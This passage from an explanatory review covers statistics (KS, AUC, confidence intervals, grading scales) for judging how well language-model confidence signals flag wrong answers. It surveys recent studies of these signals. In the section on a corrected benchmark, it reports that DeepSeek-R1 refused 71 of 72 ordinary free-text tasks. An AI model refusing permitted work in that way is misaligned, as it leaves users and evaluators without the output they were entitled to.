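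The researchers drew histograms of each signal for wrong and correct answers and used KS to measure the separation. In a balanced set like theirs, KS also determines the best possible accuracy at sorting answers into right and wrong. Accuracy is then the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, or (1 + J)/2, so its maximum is (1 + KS)/2. The fourth column applies this formula to their KS values, and the last gives the accuracy they measured.

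| Signal | KS | AUC | Best accuracy implied by KS | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token entropy | 0.238 | 0.639 | 61.9% | 60.1% |
| Log probability | 0.226 | 0.655 | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| Lexical similarity | 0.428 | 0.733 | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.376 | 0.739 | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| Semantic volume | 0.446 | 0.797 | 72.3% | 72.4% |

AUC and KS both rank semantic volume first and the two probability signals well behind the three sampling signals. But last-token entropy beats log probability on KS and loses on AUC, as does lexical similarity against semantic entropy. All five pairs of values are within the limits for a concave curve. Lexical similarity has an AUC of 0.733, close to the minimum of 0.714 for its KS value, so it behaves rather like a yes-or-no signal, with much of its separation at one threshold.

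The disagreements don't support strong conclusions. The AUCs of lexical similarity and semantic entropy differ by 0.006, and their standard deviations over three runs were 0.004 and 0.008. With 2,500 answers in each group, a KS of 0.428 should have a p-value below 10⁻¹⁹⁰, but the paper reports 10⁻²⁶. The other p-values are also too large, by varying amounts. The researchers may have computed KS on smaller subsets, in which case the KS and AUC columns don't describe quite the same answers.

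The accuracies show a more practical difficulty. KS uses the best threshold for the very answers under test, which a user would not know in advance. Li and colleagues chose their thresholds on 100 labelled answers, and they maximised the F1 score, which balances the hit rate against the share of flags that are right, instead of J. For lexical similarity and semantic entropy, the result was five to seven points below the accuracy that KS implies. For semantic volume there was no loss. (Its measured accuracy is slightly above the supposed maximum, which is possible because it is an average over three runs.)

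Other measures of separation include Cohen's d, the difference between the group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, and the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that one group's values would have to move to match the other group's distribution. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports Cohen's d values from 0.39 to 1.45 for a signal based on how a model's confidence changes during reasoning. In the equal-variance normal model, where Cohen's d equals d′, these would correspond to AUCs of 0.61 to 0.85 and KS values of 0.15 to 0.53. This conversion is unreliable outside that model, because taking the logarithm of every signal value changes Cohen's d and the Wasserstein distance but not KS or AUC.

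## How many errors must the test contain?

An AUC or KS value from a test set is an estimate, and another batch of outputs from the same model would give a somewhat different value. The size of this variation depends mainly on the number of outputs in the smaller group, which for an accurate model is the errors. A test with thousands of outputs can therefore still leave the AUC very uncertain if it contains few errors.

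### The standard error of an AUC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a formula for the standard error that needs little more than the AUC itself. With m errors, n correct outputs and a true AUC of A,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both have a higher signal than one random correct output. Q₂ is the chance that one random error has a higher signal than two random correct outputs. Both depend on the shape of the two distributions, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape has little effect on the standard error. They suggested using the values for exponential distributions:

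Q₁ = A/(2 − A), Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

For an AUC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. With 50 errors among 1,000 outputs,

SE² = (0.1875 + 49 × 0.0375 + 949 × 0.0804) / (50 × 950) = 0.00165,

so the standard error is 0.041. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side.

| Outputs | Errors | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.041 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
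| 1,000 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.68 to 0.82 |

The test with 200 outputs is the most precise of the three because it has the most errors. Even the first interval spans several of the grades people give AUC values, such as "acceptable" and "excellent".

For this AUC, the formula is close to SE² = 0.080/m + 0.038/n. With 50 errors and 950 correct outputs, the error term, 0.080/m, makes up 98% of the total. Even with unlimited correct outputs, the standard error would fall only from 0.041 to 0.040. Narrowing the interval to 0.05 on each side requires about 130 errors, or 2,600 outputs at an error rate of 5% and 13,000 at an error rate of 1%.

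*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from simulations based on health records, in which 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt. The reliability of the AUC depended on the number of events, not the event rate. The bias was near zero with 1,000 events, but this is not a minimum for testing a finished signal because the simulations also varied the data used to train the prediction models.

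### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

The Hanley-McNeil formula is useful for planning a test because it needs only a guess at the AUC. Once the signals are available, DeLong's method estimates the standard error from them without assuming a shape for their distributions. For each error, it computes the share of correct outputs with a lower signal, and for each correct output, the share of errors with a higher signal. Each set of shares averages to the AUC. The squared standard error is the variance of the errors' shares divided by m, plus the variance of the correct outputs' shares divided by n. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates* calls these shares "placement" values and notes that the method's simple structure shows what determines the variability.

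In the example of twelve outputs, the four errors have shares of 4/8, 6/8, 7/8 and 8/8. Together with the shares of the eight correct outputs, they give a standard error of 0.146. The 95% interval around the AUC of 0.78 runs from 0.50 to 1.07, although no AUC can exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil warn that when the AUC is high and the sample small, estimates scatter further towards 0.5 than towards 1, so a symmetric interval is wrong.

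A bootstrap confidence interval avoids impossible values, such as an AUC above 1. A program draws outputs at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the same size. It computes the AUC of the new set and repeats the process, often 1,000 or 2,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs. The same method works for most other measures.

With few errors, switching to a different method of computing the AUC's confidence interval does not help much. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a paper on credit risk, describes an earlier comparison that drew small samples from a very large set of borrowers. Even with ten defaulters, the normal and bootstrap intervals were similar and contained the AUC of the full set.

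Neither method can account for a kind of error that is missing from the sample. If every error in the test has a higher signal than every correct output, every resample has an AUC of 1, and both methods give an interval of zero width. With only one or two errors, this can easily happen by chance, even if the model also makes confident errors.

### Repeated samples of one prompt

The methods above assume that the outputs are independent. But researchers often sample several answers to each question, and those answers tend to be right or wrong together and to have similar signal values. Ten answers to each of 100 questions therefore carry less information than one answer to each of 1,000 questions.

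*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction from survey sampling. Clustering multiplies the variance of an average by

1 + ρ(k − 1),

where k is the mean number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 5.5 times as large as for independent answers, and the standard error 2.3 times as large. If all ten answers were always alike, the standard error would be 3.2 times as large, because the test would really contain only 100 answers. Such factors do occur in practice. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing model evaluations, cites a finding by Miller (2024) that standard errors that allow for repeated sampling can be more than three times the usual ones.

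The correction is exact only for averages, but the bootstrap can handle the AUC if it draws whole prompts, each with all its answers, instead of single answers. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) does this with 100 prompts and 100 answers to each, drawing 100 prompts with replacement for every resample. Fifty errors that come from five prompts then count more like five errors than fifty.

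Formulas also exist for clustered data. The example in *clusteredROC help*, the manual for a program that computes AUCs from such data, has 65 arteries from 36 patients. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) derives intervals that allow for clusters, for the hit rate and other rates at a fixed threshold. In its simulations, methods that ignored the clusters understated the variability.

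A signal from a trained probe also varies with the data used to train the probe. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under limits on answer length, resamples questions 4,000 times but keeps its trained predictors fixed. It notes that the results describe variation across questions and leave out the effect of retraining.

### Why small tests inflate KS

AUC and KS are both imprecise on a small test, but AUC is still right on average, while KS is too high on average. At any threshold fixed in advance, the sample's J (hit rate minus false-alarm rate) is right on average, including at the threshold where the true J is largest. But the sample KS is the largest J over all thresholds, so it is at least as high as the sample's J at that threshold and usually higher.

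The effect is clearest for a worthless signal, whose true KS is 0. For large samples without ties, its expected KS is about

0.87 × √((m + n)/(mn)),

and replacing 0.87 with 1.36 gives the 5% critical value, which a worthless signal exceeds in only one test in twenty.

| Errors | Correct outputs | Expected KS of a worthless signal | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
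| 50 | 950 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

With ten errors, a KS of 0.40 is not significant, even though it corresponds to an AUC of 0.77 in the equal-variance normal model. The example's twelve outputs are too few for the formula, but counting the 495 possible orders of four errors and eight correct outputs gives an exact answer. KS is at least 0.5 in 254 of them (51%), so the example's KS of 0.5 is no evidence that the signal works.

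Large tests have the opposite problem. With 5,000 outputs in each group, the critical value is 0.027, so a KS of 0.03 is significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. In the normal model, this signal has an AUC of 0.52. Its best threshold catches 51.5% of the errors but also flags 48.5% of the correct outputs, so it is useless for deciding what to check. A small p-value is evidence that the two distributions differ, but it doesn't measure the size of the difference.

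The p-value can also be wrong. Published tables scale the statistic in different ways, so NIST, the US standards institute, advises checking that the calculation matches the table. The usual formulas also assume no ties, so they give p-values that are too large for a signal with many ties, such as stated confidence. A permutation test avoids both problems. It shuffles the labels "correct" and "incorrect" among the outputs thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled KS is at least as large as the real one. The average shuffled KS also shows how large a value chance alone would produce.

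The ordinary bootstrap does not remove the bias in KS. A resample's KS overestimates the test set's KS for the same reason that the test set's KS overestimates the true value. A bootstrap interval for a worthless signal will therefore almost never include 0.

### Comparing two signals

Showing that one signal is better than another takes more errors than showing that it beats chance. Hanley and McNeil calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A study needs 565 errors and 565 correct outputs for each signal to tell an AUC of 0.75 from one of 0.80.

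These numbers assume that each signal has its own set of outputs. Computing both signals on the same outputs usually requires fewer errors, because an unusually easy or hard set tends to shift both AUCs in the same direction. The bootstrap accounts for this if it computes both AUCs on every resample and takes the difference. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of signals this way.

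The ordinary KS test checks whether one KS differs from zero, so it can't be used to check whether two differ from each other. Krzanowski and Hand (2011), in *Testing the difference between two Kolmogorov--Smirnov values*, proposed a test based on simulation. It assumes that both signals have the same true ROC curve and that the values for correct and incorrect outputs are each normally distributed, possibly with different spreads. The user estimates the means and spreads from the data and averages them over the two signals. A program then draws many pairs of samples from these distributions, computes the difference in KS for each pair, and counts how often it is at least as large as the observed difference. If both signals come from the same outputs, the simulated values must have the same correlation as the real ones.

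Hand and Krzanowski (2011), in *A test to compare KS statistics*, applied the test to a credit score that seemed to have deteriorated. KS was 0.378 on 500 good and 500 bad customers from the original data, and 0.304 on the same numbers of new customers. The difference of 0.074 is significant at the 10% level (critical value 0.064) but just misses the usual 5% level (0.076). They still concluded that the lender should review the score. The normal curves they fitted imply a KS of about 0.23, well below both observed values, so the assumption of normality may not suit these data.

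### When the model makes too few errors

In *Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (October 2026) faced a shortage of errors when testing some of the strongest models available. They tested Jev, Clef, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Laya, which choose among given options and attach a probability to each, and used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna in the same way. For comparison, they asked GPT-6 Sol, with and without reasoning, and the small open models Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B to write out their probabilities.

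The first set had 172 questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations, each in Spanish and English. The second had 70 case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The AUC for this second set covers only the 52 cases whose candidates included the right diagnosis. The signal was the probability of the chosen answer. The intervals came from 2,000 bootstrap resamples of questions or cases, with the two language versions kept together.

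The researchers reported an AUC only if a model had at least five correct and five incorrect answers. On the examination questions, GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language and GPT-6 Sol made one, so they reported no AUC for either model. GPT-6 Sol's one error was a disagreement with an answer key from 2011–2012 that may be out of date. With a single error, 37% of ordinary bootstrap resamples would contain no errors, which leaves the AUC undefined.

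Five errors are still too few for a precise AUC estimate. With 167 correct answers and a true AUC of 0.75, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval from 0.50 to 1.00. The same problem arises when correct answers are scarce. Laya got only five of the 52 cases right, and its AUC was 0.323, with an interval from 0.031 to 0.729. That interval includes values on both sides of 0.5, so the data do not show whether the signal is reversed.

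The cases were harder and produced enough errors to give both GPT-6 models an AUC.

| Model | Errors in 52 cases | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 0.876 | 0.773 to 0.959 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 12 | 0.872 | 0.749 to 0.957 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 31 | 0.811 | 0.679 to 0.922 |
| Clef | 21 | 0.800 | 0.668 to 0.899 |
| Jev | 26 | 0.737 | 0.598 to 0.859 |

The intervals are too wide to rank most of these models. The AUCs from the cases also cannot replace the missing examination AUCs, because Jev's AUC was 0.904 on the Spanish examination questions but only 0.737 on the cases.

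Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUC of 0.811 despite a calibration error of 0.331. It gave its chosen diagnoses an average probability of 0.73, but only 40% were right. The lower end of the interval around its AUC was 0.679, well above the 0.5 expected by chance, so 52 cases were enough to show that the signal separates correct from incorrect diagnoses, but too few to show how well.

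## What do grades such as “good” and “excellent” rest on?

The best-known grades for AUC values come from a textbook on logistic regression by David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow, who call 0.7 to 0.8 "acceptable", 0.8 to 0.9 "excellent" and anything higher "outstanding". Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, applies these grades to language models' stated confidence. Other published scales use the same boundaries but different words.

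| AUC | Hosmer and Lemeshow | Second scale | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Below acceptable | Failed | No grade |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Below acceptable | Poor | Acceptable |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | Acceptable | Fair | Fair |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | Excellent | Good | Good |
| Above 0.9 | Outstanding | Excellent | Excellent |

An AUC of 0.65 is "poor" on the second scale and "acceptable" on the third. An AUC of 0.85 is "excellent" on Hosmer and Lemeshow's scale, but "excellent" starts at 0.9 on the other two.

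The boundaries have no clear origin or scientific basis and reflect a preference for round numbers. The second scale has the same steps as American school marks, where anything under 60% is a fail. No property of a signal changes abruptly when its AUC passes 0.8, and equal steps in AUC don't correspond to equal increases in separation. In the equal-variance normal model, the group means must move 0.45 standard deviations further apart to raise the AUC from 0.7 to 0.8, and 0.62 to raise it from 0.8 to 0.9. In the same model, AUCs of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 correspond to KS values of 0.29, 0.45 and 0.64. These aren't round numbers, so if researchers usually reported KS, they would probably have drawn the lines elsewhere.

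### Grades for KS

According to *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), lenders typically consider a KS between 0.3 and 0.7 acceptable, while a value below 0.2 may indicate a poor model and one above 0.8 may indicate overfitting. The paper cites no source for these ranges and doesn't grade values from 0.2 to 0.3 or from 0.7 to 0.8. Openlayer, a company that sells software for evaluating AI, uses different cutoffs in a blog post, calling a KS above 0.40 strong and one below 0.20 weak. It adds that values of 0.30 to 0.50 are common for credit models in use.

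A single scale is hard to defend even within lending. In a chapter on KS, Mays, who edited the *Handbook of credit scoring* (2001), expects lower values for subprime loans than for prime ones. Her explanation is that models are worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in riskier markets. Brandenburger and Furth (2009), in *Cumulative Gains Model Quality Metric*, argue instead that much of the difference is arithmetic, because subprime loans have a higher share of bad accounts. They built two models from the same 1,400 or so subprime credit card accounts, using different definitions of a bad account. KS was 0.30 when about 15% of the accounts counted as bad and 0.24 when about 50% did.

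The different definitions of "bad" are a likelier cause of the gap in KS than the difference in bad rates. A looser definition moves borderline borrowers into the bad group, where they are hard to tell from the good ones. Řezáč and Řezáč likewise expect a credit score to perform better under a stricter definition. The bad rate doesn't explain the gap arithmetically, because changing it alone leaves KS the same, and a perfect model has a KS of 1 at any bad rate. Some of the gap may also be chance, since the standard error of a KS based on 210 bad accounts is about 0.04. Whatever the cause, one model just reaches the "acceptable" range and the other doesn't, although both use the same borrowers.

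How KS is calculated can also change a model's grade. Lenders often sort accounts by score into ten equal groups and measure the gap only at the borders between groups, which can miss the largest gap. On the loans that Řezáč and Řezáč studied, this method lowers KS from 0.339 to 0.324.

### Why a very high KS is a warning

Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on events after the application, such as illness or losing a job. A score that separates defaulters from other borrowers almost perfectly is therefore suspicious. The model may have overfitted, learning chance patterns in its training data that will not recur in new data, or the data may contain leaked information that nobody could have had at the time of the application. For example, a record of calls from a debt collector would predict default very well, but it exists only because the borrower has already stopped paying.

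A third cause is leaving out the difficult cases. Lenders sometimes drop clients who paid late but not late enough to count as bad. Řezáč and Řezáč warn that this gives a model "amazing predictive power", which disappears as soon as the lender applies the model to everyone.

Among uncertainty signals, the warning about very high KS values applies most directly to trained probes, which can overfit or be tested on questions they were trained on. Token entropy isn't trained on correctness labels, so a very high KS is more likely to come from an easy test set or too few errors.

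### The same signal on both scales

The normal-model conversion makes it possible to compare the grades for KS and AUC.

| KS | AUC | KS grade in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* | KS grade by Openlayer | AUC grade by Hosmer and Lemeshow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.64 | Just above poor | Just above weak | Below acceptable |
| 0.40 | 0.77 | Acceptable | Just below strong | Acceptable |
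| 0.50 | 0.83 | Acceptable | Strong | Excellent |
| 0.65 | 0.91 | Acceptable | Strong | Outstanding |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | No grade | Strong | Outstanding |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | Possible overfitting | Strong | Outstanding |

The "acceptable" range for KS, 0.3 to 0.7, corresponds to AUCs from 0.71 to 0.93, so it overlaps all three AUC grades. At the top of the table, the grades for a signal with a KS of 0.20 are consistently low. At the bottom, a single result receives the highest grade on one scale and a warning on another.

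This also happens with real signals, where the conversion is only approximate. In the TriviaQA comparison by Li and colleagues, lexical similarity and semantic entropy both have "acceptable" AUCs. But by Openlayer's KS boundary of 0.40, only lexical similarity is strong (0.428, against 0.376 for semantic entropy), even though its AUC is slightly lower.

### Grades as targets

A baseless boundary can still influence what researchers publish. Someone whose model has an AUC of 0.69 has a reason to try other predictors or remove a few outliers until the result becomes "acceptable". In July 2022, researchers downloaded all of PubMed, a large database of medical papers, to look for signs of this. Their program searched more than 19 million abstracts and found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 of them. About 30% of these values were limits of confidence intervals.

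The team counted the AUC estimates in bins of 0.01 and compared the counts with a spline, a smooth curve fitted to the histogram. They left out values with only one decimal, such as 0.8, because rounding alone would create peaks there. If researchers never adjusted their analyses to reach a grade, the histogram should be smooth, though nobody knows its exact shape. The actual histogram had a large excess just above 0.7, a shortage below 0.8, and further excesses just above 0.8 and 0.9. The deviations from the smooth curve amounted to thousands of results.

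Several checks support the finding. The pattern remained when the team kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. The distribution of confidence interval limits, which authors have less reason to push over a boundary, was generally smoother. Near the boundaries, the program sometimes counted a value from a sentence about the grades as a result. But a mention of 0.7 fell into the bin that ended at 0.70, so these mistakes made the jump above 0.7 look smaller than it was.

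Journals could also have caused the pattern by rejecting papers with lower AUCs, so the team looked separately at PLOS ONE, which welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. Its papers showed a similar pattern, with many more values just above 0.8 than just below. This suggests that authors caused the pattern. Some may have reanalysed their data until the AUC was high enough, while others may have tested several models and put only the best in the abstract. A histogram can't identify which papers have inflated values.

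A researcher who tests an uncertainty signal has similar freedom to choose the prompt, the number of samples and the model that judges the answers, and each choice can change the AUC. An "excellent" AUC of 0.81 is weaker evidence if the researcher tried twenty versions and reported one.

Authors also apply these labels loosely. The team found abstracts that called AUCs below 0.75 "excellent", though none of the three scales in the first table uses that label for values so low. An earlier review of the labels in 58 papers recommended reporting AUC values without labels.

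### What grades are good for

Labels such as "good" and "excellent" give readers who are new to a field a first idea of whether a value of 0.78 is high. Within one field, where researchers test similar models on similar data, a shared scale also allows rough comparisons. If researchers choose the scale before seeing the results, they can't pick the most flattering one afterwards.

A scale is most informative when it reflects what others in the field have achieved. According to Openlayer, credit models in use commonly have a KS of 0.30 to 0.50, and that range is more useful to a lender than the word "strong". A new credit score with a KS of 0.25 would be worse than many competitors' scores, and a KS of 0.75 would be unusually high and should be checked. But the range doesn't apply to a language model answering trivia questions, where the errors have different causes.

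Even a well-chosen scale grades only how well the signal ranks outputs. The benefit of acting on the signal also depends on the error rate and on what happens to the flagged outputs.

### Three graded signals at work

Burleigh compared graded signals in a practical task, scoring school students' work. The data came from 1,200 conversations in which a chatbot on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, asked students to explain their reasoning on four high-school maths problems. The models had to decide whether a student had met a particular criterion. Three experts had independently made each of these 2,100 decisions, and a model's decision counted as correct if it matched the majority of the experts.

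Large models usually score more accurately than small ones, but they cost more. In a cascade, a small model makes every decision first and outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system flags the decision and escalates it to a large model, which makes it again. Burleigh tested three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4-nano with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model scored all 2,100 decisions, so Burleigh could simulate the cascade at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99.

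Burleigh measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is agreement with the experts after correcting for chance. Burleigh chose the cheapest threshold at which the cascade's kappa was within 0.02 of the large model's, or the threshold with the highest kappa if none came that close. The 0.02 tolerance was set at a tenth of the width of a grade on a popular scale for kappa, which Burleigh also used to call the experts' agreement "substantial".

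| Small model | AUC | Grade | Decisions escalated | Kappa, small model alone | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model alone | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.857 | Excellent | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.757 | Acceptable | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.678 | Below acceptable | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

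Signals with better grades did not consistently produce better cascades. The cascade using the "acceptable" signal came closest to its large model, with a loss of 0.007 in kappa, compared with 0.017 for the "excellent" one, but it had to escalate almost half of the decisions to do so. The Gemini cascade saved the largest share of the cost and lost the most accuracy.

Burleigh concludes that the quality of the confidence signal determines how well a cascade works. The Claude and GPT cascades had no statistically detectable loss compared with their large models, while the Gemini cascade did. But the 95% interval for the change in kappa runs from −0.039 to +0.005 for Claude and from −0.042 to −0.010 for Gemini. These intervals overlap for most of their length, so they are weak evidence that the Gemini cascade lost more than the Claude cascade.

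The test was also easier for Claude, because Haiku's kappa was already within 0.036 of Opus's. The Claude cascade had to raise kappa by 0.016 to come within the tolerance, compared with 0.050 for Gemini and 0.073 for GPT. The order changes if the cascades are ranked by how much of the gap between the small and the large model they closed, which was 92% for GPT, 61% for Gemini and 53% for Claude. The Gemini cascade had the same kappa as Haiku alone (0.783) at about two thirds of the cost, $1.09 per 1,000 decisions compared with $1.64.

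The larger gap to close and a weaker ranking are more plausible reasons for the GPT cascade's many escalations than GPT-5.4-nano's underconfidence, which is Burleigh's explanation. The model's stated confidence was on average lower than its accuracy, but the simulation tried every threshold, and a lower one would have compensated for values that were uniformly too low.

The Gemini signal had a practical flaw that its AUC doesn't reveal. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100. Even at the highest threshold tested, the cascade escalated only 13% of the decisions, and the only way to escalate more was to send everything to the large model. A signal with the same AUC but more evenly spread values would have offered thresholds that escalate between 13% and 100% of the decisions.

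Flash-Lite's grade is also uncertain. It made about 220 errors, which gives a 95% interval for the AUC of roughly 0.64 to 0.72, and this includes the 0.7 boundary for "acceptable". The grade also depends on which decisions are included. All three experts agreed on 90% of the decisions, and on these Flash-Lite's AUC was 0.720, which is "acceptable". On the other 10%, where one expert disagreed with the other two, it was 0.512, close to chance. Claude Haiku's AUC fell from 0.876 ("excellent") on the unanimous decisions to 0.620 (below "acceptable") on the rest.

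## How well do the signals of current language models separate errors?

The AUC of recent language models' stated confidence averages about 0.70, but it ranges from chance level to just above 0.80. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models in March and April 2026, each on up to 1,500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional knowledge. Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100.

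| Model | AUC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.806 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.800 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.769 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.765 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.498 |

The order of the top models is uncertain. Opus 4.6 answered 95.1% of its 1,500 questions correctly, leaving only about 74 errors, so the Hanley-McNeil formula gives an interval of about 0.75 to 0.87 for its AUC. The broad differences between models are real, though. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) compared these AUCs with results for 20 of the models on another sample of 500 MMLU questions and found a correlation of 0.88.

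The AUC also depends on the subject. It averaged 0.750 on applied and professional questions, but only 0.662 on natural science and 0.655 on formal reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest spread, with 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science. Its overall AUC was 0.712, even though its confidence failed to separate correct from incorrect answers in one of the six subject groups. Cacioli warns that most subject profiles of single models are unreliable, because many are based on fewer than 20 errors per subject. The intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro's two AUCs are far apart, but it is also the most extreme of 33 cases.

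### The reversed signal that was a scoring error

In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (April 2026) reported an AUC of 0.031 for DeepSeek-R1, much lower than 0.769. An AUC of 0.031 would mean that the model was almost always more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

The study gave 20 models 524 tasks each. After every answer, the model decided whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. The two decisions form a confidence scale with four levels, from "withdraw, no bet" to "keep and bet". A screen first excluded models whose decisions looked uninformative, such as those that kept nearly every wrong answer or withdrew most of their right ones. The 14 models that passed had a mean AUC of 0.624.

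In November 2026, Cacioli published a correction. DeepSeek-R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 tasks in a group that asked for free-text answers. The test software recorded each refusal as "keep and bet" by default, then scored it as an error. The published counts show how this affected the AUC.

| Decision | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Refusals scored as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep and bet | 6 | 0 | 71 |
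| Keep, no bet | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Withdraw, bet | 166 | 5 | 0 |
| Withdraw, no bet | 256 | 1 | 0 |

Refusals made up 71 of the 77 apparent errors, and all 71 had the highest confidence level. Only 6 of the 446 correct answers reached that level, so nearly every pair of a refusal and a correct answer was in the wrong order, with the refusal given higher confidence.

Without the refusals, the AUC is 0.319, which is still below 0.5, but it is based on only six errors and its interval runs from 0.22 to 0.50. The decision to keep or withdraw an answer shows no reversal, since the model withdrew all six wrong answers. The low AUC comes from the bets, which the model placed on five of its six wrong answers but only 39% of its correct ones.

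The corrected analysis drops the free-text tasks for all models, partly because the automatic marking was unreliable. On the remaining 452 tasks, 15 models pass the screen, with a mean AUC of 0.644. That mean is slightly inflated because the revised screen passes a model only if its decisions correlate with correctness on these same tasks. Four models with too little evidence to pass or fail have a mean AUC of 0.532, and the mean for all 20 models is 0.61.

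These AUCs are a poor guide to how well the same models separate errors when they state a percentage. Across the 20 models, the AUC on these tasks had zero correlation with the AUC on MMLU. DeepSeek-R1 is one example. Gemma 3 12B is the opposite case, because it passed the screen but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUC of 0.505.

### Signals that need training

A model that reasons before it answers produces hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its uncertainty can rise and fall along the way. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) measured uncertainty at every token in five small open models. They summarised each run in 30 numbers, such as the mean uncertainty in the early, middle and late parts, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. They then trained a logistic regression on labelled examples to predict from these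 numbers whether the final answer was right. For comparison, they computed self-certainty, an existing signal that measures how far the token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, averaged over the whole run.

| Model | Profile, GSM8K | Self-certainty, GSM8K | Profile, ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 |
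| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 |

On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the profile clearly beat self-certainty for four of the five models. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct runs than in incorrect ones. The first 300 tokens alone gave an AUC of up to 0.801, so a user could stop a doubtful run early and start again. Results were much less consistent on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, where the AUC for Qwen 2.5 was close to chance despite being the highest on GSM8K.

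Training can also change the model itself. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions from TriviaQA and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answer. The signal was the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Their training method makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and moves the model towards the copies that did best. When a copy said it knew the answer, it earned two points if its answer was right and none if it was wrong. When it said it didn't know, it earned one point either way.

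The AUC rose to about 0.75 for the 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.601 for the 3B version. Wang and colleagues' training, by contrast, improved calibration without raising the AUC. Part of the difference may come from a change in which questions the 3B model got wrong. Its accuracy rose from 36% to 51%, so the AUCs before and after training describe different sets of errors.

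The models learned more than which trivia topics sound familiar. Park and colleagues taught the 1.5B version a set of invented facts, then trained its self-assessment only on TriviaQA. On questions about the invented facts, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which corresponds to a rise in AUC from 0.56 to 0.68 under the equal-variance normal model.

The same conversion allows a rough comparison with larger commercial models, for which the researchers report d′ from yes-or-no replies.

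| Model | Accuracy on TriviaQA | d′ | AUC in the normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 51% | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

A small model's uncertainty signal can therefore separate correct answers from errors about as well as a much larger model's. But the larger models make few errors on these questions, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect. For both small and large models, most of the better AUCs lie between 0.70 and 0.85, a range in which catching most errors still means flagging many correct answers.

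### Hallucinations and response length

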